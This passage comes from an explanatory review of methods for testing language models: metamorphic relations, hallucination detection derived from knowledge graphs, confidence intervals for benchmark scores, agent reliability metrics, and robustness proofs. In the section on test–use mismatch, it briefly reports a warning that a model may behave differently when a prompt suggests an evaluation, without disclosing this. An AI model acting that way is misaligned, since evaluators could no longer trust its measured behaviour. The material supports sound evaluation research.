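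| Reordering sentences: same answer | Swapping "Ann is 40" and "Ben is 35" changes the answer to who is older | Swapping "Maria phoned Elena" and "She was ill" changes the answer to who was ill | 14% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence: same answer | Adding "The shop has a blue door" changes the total of a bill | The added sentence is "Prices exclude tax", which does matter | 11% |

In every example in the second column, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the violation doesn't show which one. It also doesn't prove that the change caused the error, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt.

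### One test from start to finish

Cho and colleagues found a violation by GPT-4 in natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The following example uses invented sentences to show a test like theirs.

1. The tester takes a source input from a collection. The premise is "A man is playing a song on his guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man is performing for an audience".
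2. A second language model paraphrases the premise as "A man plays a guitar song".
3. The tester checks that the paraphrase kept the meaning.
4. The model under test receives both versions with identical instructions. It answers "neutral" to the first and "entailment" to the second.
5. The labels differ, so the test fails.

A person can then see that "entailment" is wrong, since neither premise mentions an audience, but the program did not need the correct answer to report the failure.

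The third step is the hardest to automate. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes using an inference model to check that the original sentence and the new one entail each other. Checking only that the original entails the new one can miss lost details. For example, "A man is playing a song" follows from the original premise but leaves out the guitar, which the reverse check would catch.

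Inference models often accept ungrammatical text, so the same method also uses a language model to compare the log-perplexity of the original and the rewrite, which measures how unlikely each sentence is. If the rewrite scores much higher, a failure might only reflect its garbled wording. Using the difference between the two scores avoids penalising a source sentence that was already unusual.

These checks reduce false alarms but add another component that can make mistakes. The inference model performs the same task that GPT-4 got wrong in the example from Cho and colleagues, so it could accept a bad paraphrase for similar reasons.

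### What half a million tests found

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them in a tool. They used it to run 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model. The tests covered answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, sentiment analysis, and relation extraction, in which the model states how two things in a text are related. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the tool as open-source and extensible.

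On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied more between tasks, from 12% for question answering to 32% for relation extraction, and most between relations, from almost 0% to 80%. The 80% rate came from swapping two entities whose relationship has a direction, so a model that first answers "parent of" should answer "child of" after the swap.

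The three researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine faults and 38% to be false alarms. They had sampled about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common violations were in that combination, so the 62% is not an estimate for all violations. If it did apply to all of them, about 11% of the tests would have found a genuine fault.

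Most false alarms came from faulty rewriting. In one case, the program misspelled "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul", which few people would recognise. Others came from comparing outputs. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score the similarity of two free-text answers and normally treated a score above 0.8 as agreement. The model often scored "unknown" and a longer phrase with the same meaning too low, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In relation extraction, 24% of the false alarms occurred because several answers were valid. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

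Comparing outputs caused no false alarms on the inference task, because every answer is one of three fixed labels. Terragni suggests that code is also promising, since a program can check whether generated code compiles and passes its tests. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language software reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, which supports his conclusion that language models make false alarms neither more nor less common.

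In one of the 36 relations, the tester sends the same input twice and expects the same answer. These tests found violations 10% of the time. Inserting a word produced violations in 17% of tests, on the same four tasks and with almost the same number of tests. More than half of the apparent effect of inserting a word could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, or a failure to recognise equivalent answers. Cho and colleagues list word insertion among their most effective relations, and many of its violations may well reveal wrong answers. But a tester needs the unchanged input as a baseline before attributing violations to the inserted word.

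Repeating the tests helped only partly. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 violations and ran each test nine more times. The violation occurred in all ten runs in 28% of cases, and in at least six runs in 62%. Overall, persistence did not distinguish real faults from false alarms, as 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms occurred every time. Because a bad paraphrase is bad in every run, 46% of the false alarms caused by rewriting persisted through all ten runs, compared with at most 11% of those caused by comparing outputs.

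False alarms matter less when a tester uses the same suite to compare two versions of a system. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations suited to the product, running them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watching for a change in the failure rate. Both runs will include faulty paraphrases, so these should affect the comparison much less than they affect either rate. Such a test does not locate the cause of a failure. A developer can revise the prompt or filter the output, but as Terragni acknowledges, the cause may lie in billions of learned weights. A company that only buys access to a model could not change those weights, so this objection matters more to the model's developer.

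### Consistent mistakes

A model that gives the same wrong answer to both inputs passes an equivalence test. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happened because their source inputs came from datasets that included the correct answers. Across all tasks, the source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, including 27% where the model still satisfied the relation and 10% where it violated it. A single metamorphic test therefore missed almost three quarters of the wrong source answers.

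The overall figure is somewhat unreliable because the labels for relation extraction exclude some valid answers. The result for inference is clearer because its labels are fixed. The source answer was wrong in 29% of inference tests, but violations caught only about a fifth of those errors, or 6% of all inference tests. Applying several relations to each input would catch more, but a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another could still pass them all.

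On the other hand, in about 11% of tests the source answer was correct and the model violated the relation. Checking only the source answers would have missed these cases. Some are false alarms, but in others the model made a mistake on the follow-up input. Metamorphic tests are useful even to a tester who has labels, but the results don't support using them instead of labels when looking for hallucinations.

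### Deriving questions with known answers

One way to catch consistent mistakes without labelling questions by hand is to calculate the right answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Drowzee* with facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. They collected 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 people, places and other entities. Each fact relates two entities, as in "the Louvre is located in Paris".

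Drowzee then derives new facts with Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction. For example, the rule for transitive relations is

$$\frac{\mathrm{located\_in}(a,b)\qquad \mathrm{located\_in}(b,c)}{\mathrm{located\_in}(a,c)}$$

Given that the Louvre is in Paris and Paris is in France, the program uses a rule to derive that the Louvre is in France. It also has four other kinds of rule.

| Rule | Known fact | Derived result |
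|---|---|---|
| Negation | A horse is bigger than a cat | "A horse is not bigger than a cat" is false |
| Symmetry | A is different from B | B is different from A |
| Inverse | A was influenced by B | B influenced A |
| Composition | A and B each took part in the First World War | A and B took part in the same war |

A template turns the derived fact into a question with a known answer. The template can also reverse the question's meaning, so if the answer to "Did A and B take part in the same war?" is yes, the answer to "Did A and B take part in completely different wars?" is no. The model must answer yes, no or "I don't know", and list the knowledge it used.

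A model's reasons matter because it can reach the right answer from false claims. Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, and the model correctly answered yes. But its explanation gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960 instead of 1880 and had him fighting in Chechnya.

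To check the reasons, Drowzee extracts relations from the model's explanation and compares them with the relevant facts. If $R$ is the set of relations in the response and $G$ the set in the knowledge base, their similarity is

$$J(R,G)=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|}$$

The program makes the same calculation for the entities, and reports a hallucination if either score is below 0.8. This threshold is quite strict. If the knowledge base has two relevant facts, and the model states both along with a third that is true but unnecessary, the similarity is 2/3, or 0.67, and the program would flag a sound answer. Drowzee also counts "I don't know" as correct, so a model that never answered anything would get a hallucination rate of zero.

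Li and colleagues generated 7,200 questions and tested six models on them. The hallucination rate ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model. About half of the hallucinations involved faulty inference, and about 40% involved false knowledge. Questions generated with the transitive rule produced the most hallucinations. The questions were difficult and artificially constructed, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates do not indicate how often current models hallucinate in ordinary use.

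The accuracy figure for the detector also needs care. Li and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of flagged answers are real hallucinations. They checked 270 cases, found all of them correctly classified, and applied Laplace's rule for estimating a probability after $n$ successes in $n$ trials:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}=\frac{271}{272}\approx 0.996$$

They had used the same 270 cases to choose the threshold, so a fair estimate would require new cases. In a separate comparison on 100 human-verified cases, Drowzee scored 100% and its closest competitor, FActScore, scored 97%. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

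The successor adds questions about time. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the television series *Ben 10*, which ran from 2005 to 2008. The question is whether it aired between one and three years after 2000. The program calculates that the answer would be yes only for reference years from 2002 (2005 − 3) to 2007 (2008 − 1), so for 2000 the answer is no. Claude 3.5 gave the correct dates for the series but still answered yes. Across nine models, the hallucination rate on such questions ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%.

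A more recent benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (2026), also builds its questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts like Drowzee's. It chooses entities dynamically and combines several of their relations in one question. A changing set of questions can cover a wider range of knowledge than a fixed one and is harder for a model to memorise. *KGHaluBench* reports separate hallucination rates for breadth and depth of knowledge, classifying each error by the stage of checking that detected it.

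All these methods move the problem of the oracle to the knowledge base. Prolog answers no when it cannot derive a statement, so a missing fact can make a correct answer look false. Valid rules also preserve bad data. One of Drowzee's illustrations starts from the claim that the novelist Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto and deduces that he is located in Japan. Kyoto is his birthplace, and a person's location changes, so the deduction could become false even though the rule is valid. (Which false statements should count as hallucinations is a further question for the tester.)

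### How much testing is enough

Supporters of coverage criteria can reasonably object that behavioural testing has no obvious stopping point. A tester could run a million paraphrases, for example, without testing whether the model understands negation.

One reply is to measure coverage over inputs or requirements instead of neurons. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities, and combining each with three test types gives 30 cells, though some make no sense for a given task. If 24 cells apply and a suite has tests in 18 of them, its coverage is 0.75. This fits Huang and colleagues' general definition of a coverage criterion, with cells as the test objectives. The score does not depend on the model's architecture.

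The same idea extends to combinations. Ten capabilities, four languages and three text lengths give 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations. Pairwise testing, an established method for ordinary software, requires only that every pair of values occurs together in some test. Here 40 tests are enough, one for each capability in each language, with the lengths rotated among them. These tests could miss a fault that appears only with one particular combination of capability, language and length.

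Some evidence suggests that organising tests by capability helps to find faults. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. In another, the team behind a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList, although the company had already tested the model extensively. But participants with CheckList also had tools for generating examples, so the improvement may not come from the table of capabilities alone.

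The main weakness of input coverage is that somebody has to write the list. A tester can count a network's neurons after defining them, but there is no complete list of what people might ask a language model to do. Existing research covers these tasks unevenly. The catalogue by Cho and colleagues has 32 relations for sentiment analysis, 20 of them from a single paper, and only one for general plagiarism detection. A single easy test can also fill a cell without revealing much about the capability.

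Even so, a gap in this kind of coverage is easy to interpret. A developer who learns that the suite has no tests of negation in French knows which tests to write next, while the index of an inactive neuron gives no such guidance. But the score gives rare and common requests equal weight, so even 100% coverage would not show how often the model fails in use.

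## The view that quality should be stated as measured error rates and bounds

A company considering a language model for its help desk needs to know how often the model will give customers a wrong answer. Coverage scores and lists of failed tests do not provide that number. Some researchers therefore argue that the useful claim about a model is a failure rate on a stated population of inputs, with its uncertainty. An example is "On requests like those that customers sent in September, 10% of the model's answers are wrong, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 12.6%."

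Nobody can try every prompt, and a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time because its outputs vary between runs. The strongest argument for this view is that random sampling deals with both problems. The precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a random sample of 500 requests gives about as precise an error rate for a billion requests as for a million. A company can also compare the measured error rate with that of its own staff, which it cannot do with neuron coverage.

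### What a sample can establish

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of questions. If a model answers a share $\bar s$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}},\qquad \bar s\pm1.96\times\mathrm{SE}$$

If a model answers 90% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 90% plus or minus 2.6 points. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many questions.

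When a test finds no failures in 300 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The tester can instead calculate the highest failure rate at which 300 passes would still be plausible. If each trial fails with probability $p$, all 300 pass with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

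When a test of $n$ trials produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a 1% bound is weak for a busy service, since a system that answers 100,000 requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still meet it.

### Related questions, repeated answers and paired comparisons

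These calculations assume independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose 500 questions come from 100 passages, and the model always gets the five questions on a passage either all right or all wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the interval for a model that scores 90% widens from 2.6 points to 5.9.

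Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Miller's correction adds up how far the scores within each group, or cluster, deviate from the average together:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$. On DROP, a reading test, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The correction also applies to the paraphrase tests of the behavioural approach, because ten rewordings of one question form a cluster.

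Repeating a question removes a different source of error. The uncertainty in a score comes partly from which questions the test includes and partly from the randomness of each answer. With $K$ answers per question, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats do not add new questions.

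Some testers set the temperature to zero to avoid this randomness, but Miller advises against it. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. In normal use the model is right 67% of the time. At temperature zero it always gives the more probable answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions, so its measured accuracy is 75%.

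When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their totals, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose model A gets 450 of 500 right and model B gets 435. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the difference is 3 points plus or minus 4, so B could be the better model. But if A alone is right on 20 questions, B alone is right on five, and the two match on the rest, the paired interval is 3 points plus or minus 1.9.

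Miller also calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference between two models. In one example, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, assuming no randomness in individual answers and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. With 198 questions and one random answer to each, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is about 13 points. Taking ten answers to each question reduces this to 7.5 points.

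### Two meanings of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed these issues in two documents in 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 450 of 500 right, its benchmark accuracy is 90%, with no uncertainty. The 2.6-point margin of error applies only to its generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider set of questions.

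NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical technique that evaluators of AI seldom use. In a simple version, each language model $m$ has an ability $a_m$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$, and the probability $p$ of a correct answer follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_m-d_i$$

A language model with an ability of 2 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 only 27% of the time. When NIST fitted statistical models of this kind to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, it got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with simple averaging. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which the tester has to check.

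The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. This difference affects whether a developer should use majority voting. Taking the majority of three answers would raise accuracy to 92% for a model with an independent 83% chance of being right each time it answered, but would change nothing for a model that always got the same 83% of questions right and the rest wrong.

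The other document was a draft guide to running benchmarks. NIST opened it for public comment until the end of March with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. It recommends running several trials per question, calculating how many questions are needed, and reporting uncertainty with every result. It also calls for tuning prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final score. The best ROC AUC figures for LUNA were not produced this way.

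### Suites that measure many qualities

Broad trustworthiness suites measure many qualities at once. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in November 2022, measured language models' accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on a range of tasks (Liang, Mai and colleagues, *HELM Lite*, 2023). DecodingTrust followed in 2023 and covered eight perspectives. TrustLLM, released in 2024, covered truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. HELM is now in maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

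Newer suites generate new questions or focus on one field. *TRUSTEVAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds advanced AI risks as a seventh dimension and builds new tests from material that a program finds on the web. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers only mental health and tests 12 models on eight qualities, including whether a model recognises a crisis and refers the user to help.

Error rates and bounds all depend on how failure is defined. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025), which uses four of DecodingTrust's dimensions, points out that most trustworthiness metrics count a refusal as an inaccurate answer. A cautious model can therefore get a low score without saying anything false.

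Combining the scores causes further problems. TrustEval averages the task scores within each dimension, and some studies then average the dimensions. The two results below are from *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), which compares pruned models, from which developers have removed some of the weights.

| Pruning method | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
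| Unstructured SparseGPT | 81.1 | 58.4 | 63.8 | 38.4 | 60.5 |
| 4:8 Wanda | 74.9 | 52.7 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 61.4 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four columns. 4:8 Wanda scores higher overall, although it is worse on three of them, because its 16-point lead on fairness outweighs its deficits on the other three. A company that cared mainly about privacy would choose the other model.

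An average also doesn't show why a system scored badly. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives AI agents a composite trust score out of 100. Sarvam 105B scored 57.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.7. Sarvam's model most often failed by obeying unsafe instructions, while Llama more often failed to finish the task. Developers would need different fixes for these problems.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose a profile of eight scores, each in a band from 0 to 4 and with its own confidence interval. Anyone who combines the scores must state the weights in advance. Certain failures override the normal scoring, so an agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets 0 for safety. That threshold seems very lenient, since an agent with a rate of 19% would escape the override. The result can also depend on whether the tester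 compares the threshold with the measured rate or with the upper end of its interval. Two unsafe actions in 20 trials give a rate of 10%, which is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs empirical validation.

### Agents over repeated runs

Single-run accuracy is particularly uninformative for agents, because one bad step can make a long task fail. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task will succeed at least once in five attempts on nearly every task, but it will succeed in all five on only 33% of them. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same single-run accuracy, but its users can learn which tasks to give it.

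Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference directly. They run each of $T$ tasks five times, calculate the success rate $\hat p_t$ for each task, and define outcome consistency as

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The small number of runs inflates the score somewhat. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should get 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because chance sometimes produces four or five matching results.

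Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability in the paper. Robustness is the share of accuracy that remains after the tester rewords instructions, makes tools fail or changes data formats. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how severe the violations are.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to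 reworded instructions varied widely. Newer models had better-calibrated confidence, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

The sample is small for such comparisons. With 26 tasks and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is about 15 percentage points either way, and running each task five times does not add new tasks. Rabanser and colleagues removed the other 24 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, and acknowledge that this may overestimate reliability in normal use.

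They leave safety out of the overall reliability score, because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score does not entirely avoid the problem, since it is also an average:

$$R_{\text{saf}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with major violations in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and only those separate figures distinguish a few wrongly formatted records from a deleted database.

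*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts these measures and keeps them separate. It requires organisations to set a minimum result for each before the runs begin, so a high score on one measure cannot make up for a dangerous result on another.

### What a proof of robustness covers

Testing a model on a random sample of inputs gives little protection against an attacker who searches for an input that makes it fail. Formal verification aims instead to prove that no input in a defined region changes the model's answer. In 2020, researchers verified sentiment classifiers with up to three transformer layers in this way, allowing limited changes to the vectors of one or two words.

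A verifier calculates a range for every quantity in the network instead of a single value. Suppose a small attention layer draws on two tokens with fixed values of 1 and −0.5, and the network answers "positive" if the output is above 0. Over all permitted changes, the first token's attention score stays between 1 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The first token's weight is lowest when its score is 1 and the other is 0.5, which gives

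$$w\ge\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0.5}}\approx0.62,\qquad \text{output}=w-0.5(1-w)\ge0.43$$

The answer therefore stays "positive" for every permitted change, including changes nobody has tried. If the ranges were 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.5, the lowest calculated output would be −0.23 and the proof would fail. The network might still be robust, since the two extreme scores might never occur together.

Ranges ignore such connections between quantities, so they tend to widen with every layer, which makes large models much harder to verify. Generated text is even harder to verify because a change in one token can affect the tokens after it. Published proofs have mostly covered small classifiers rather than models with billions of weights that write free text. Like metamorphic tests, these proofs do not detect mistakes that a model makes consistently.

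Another way to prove robustness is to use the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than $K$ times that distance. If the "positive" score exceeds the "negative" score by 3, and the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 2, no input change smaller than 1.5 can flip the label. For fully connected networks and CNNs, a tester can get an upper limit on $K$ by multiplying the upper limits for each layer.

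Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case of their proof, each token is a single number. A token at 0 gives equal weight to all $N$ tokens, and its output then changes at a rate of

$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac1N$$

where $a$ comes from the learned weights and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the tokens. With $a=1$ and tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, the rate is 1 when $t$ is 1, 67 when $t$ is 10 and 6,667 when $t$ is 100. In the last case, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 58. The small change shifts most of the attention onto one distant token.

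Despite the theorem, deployed models have finite sensitivity. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors have a maximum size, and Kim and colleagues note that attention has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. But that constant depends on the size of the inputs, and according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) the known bounds also grow with the length of the text. Multiplying the bounds across layers loosens them further. A bound of 10 per layer would become $10^{32}$ over 32 layers, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

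Kim and colleagues designed an alternative that bases attention on the distance between vectors and uses the same weights for queries and keys. Its Lipschitz constant is finite whatever the size of the inputs. This would help only developers who build a model with it, since a tester cannot change the attention in an existing model.

### Certificates from random samples

Sampling can also support a guarantee for a region of inputs, if the tester accepts a small chance of error. One method for text classifiers makes many copies of the input, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and takes the majority label. Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy shows only four. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement appears in only 20% of the copies, and the rest are unchanged. The share of copies labeled "positive" can therefore fall by at most 20 percentage points.

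Suppose the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 random versions "positive". With 95% confidence, the true share is at least 77.9%. After any one-word replacement it would still be at least 57.9%, so "positive" would keep its majority. With two replacements, at least one appears in 36.8% of the versions, which could bring the share down to 41.1%, so the guarantee does not extend to two words.

The calculation needs no access to the model's internal values, so it works on models of any size. However, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and certifying a review takes 1,000 runs of the classifier. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, not to the original classifier's answer to the full text. The permitted changes may include some that should often change a review's label, such as replacing "good" with "bad", but the certificate guarantees that the label stays the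 same.

### When the test differs from use

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for a test whose mix of questions differs from real use. Suppose a 500-question test contains 400 simple questions, on which a model scores 95%, and 100 questions that need several steps, on which it scores 70%. Its overall score is 90%, with a confidence interval from 87.4% to 92.6%. If half of real requests need several steps, accuracy in use will be 82.5%, well below that interval. A tester who knows the real mix can reweight the results, but the interval then widens to about 4.6 points either way because the test has only 100 multi-step questions.

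Reweighting cannot correct for requests that the test omits, and users change what they ask as they learn what a system can do. The International Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and may not mention this in its output. It adds that the same model may have materially different capabilities when companies serve it with different settings.

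Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. If a model has memorised 100 of 500 questions and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 84%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 80.8% to 87.2%, which excludes the model's true accuracy of 80% on new questions. A larger test with the same proportion of memorised questions would be more misleading, because the interval would be narrower but still centred on the inflated score.

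Testers can keep their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. This keeps developers from inflating scores by training on the questions, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like those that led Rabanser and colleagues to discard almost half of the τ-bench tasks.

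The benchmark in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* generates new questions as models develop, so a difference between this year's score and last year's may come from the questions rather than the models. Running the older and newer models on the same new questions avoids this problem and allows a paired comparison, if the older model is still available.

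## Does covering more of a network find more faults?

Supporters of coverage criteria expect a test set that exercises more of a network to find more of its faults. People who test by behaviour or error rates see no need to count neurons. This is therefore the first point where experiments can help choose between the views.

Coverage is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults than other sets of the same size and variety. Otherwise a tester could get the same benefit by adding tests, or choosing more varied ones, without looking inside the model. Suppose one set has 1,000 questions, covers 60% of the neurons and exposes 40 wrong answers, while another has 2,000 questions, covers 70% and exposes 80. Both sets find four wrong answers per 100 questions, so the second finds more only because it is larger. The DeepGauge experiments did not separate the effect of coverage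 from the effect of test set size.

### Test sets of equal size

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-20, an image classifier, and got a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%, so the first increase is not good evidence that coverage responds to faults.

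They then kept the size of the test sets fixed. For each attack method and each of nine network and dataset pairs, they drew 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial inputs. If coverage rises with the number of faults, sets with more adversarial inputs should have higher coverage. They measured this relationship with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

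Across 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least moderate strength (0.4 or more) in only one, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron criteria, reaching 0.4 or more in five combinations. Even so, its correlation on one self-driving network was 0.53 when the attack blocked parts of the image and −0.65 when it changed the lighting. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial inputs produce activations in much the same regions as ordinary inputs, so counting the regions cannot separate them.

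The best result for coverage came from surprise coverage, which measures how far the inputs differ from the training data. Its density-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine networks. For LeNet-5, the correlation was 0.91 or higher under all four attacks.

However, these correlations depended on the upper limit that the tester sets for surprise, which has no agreed value. Inputs above the limit don't count towards any section. Chen and colleagues first set it at the highest value in the data. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising 10% of inputs, the correlations for LeNet-5 fell to between −0.23 and 0.08, and those for ResNet-20 fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. Testers cannot simply leave the limit at the maximum, because it is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic-sign recognition.

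Chen and colleagues also tried test sets with no adversarial inputs, where the only faults were mistakes on ordinary images and recordings. These are closer to hallucinations, which also occur on ordinary inputs. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4, and 45 of them were not statistically significant. But this was a weak test, because error rates hardly differ between random sets of ordinary inputs, which leaves little variation for coverage to predict. For a classifier that is 68% accurate, the error rates of sets of 1,000 images typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points.

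### Robustness and retraining

A year earlier, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) had addressed the question by measuring the robustness of networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, then retrained each one on adversarial images from three attacks, which gave 100 networks in total. They estimated each network's robustness using the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an image must change before the network labels it differently.

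Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score, on one of the two datasets.

This is weaker evidence against coverage than it first appears. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network trained on a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not from the thoroughness of the tests. Such differences can depend heavily on settings such as the coverage threshold. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a 54-layer image classifier had slightly higher neuron coverage than a 21-layer one at a threshold of 0.45 (98.0% against 97.3%), but less than half as much at 0.9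 (20.4% against 43.1%).

The retraining results are more relevant because developers usually fix a neural network by training it again with the failed tests included, whereas they can fix ordinary software by editing the code. If high-coverage tests are more valuable, retraining on them should produce better networks. But Dong and colleagues found no positive link between how much the adversarial images raised coverage and how much retraining on them improved robustness.

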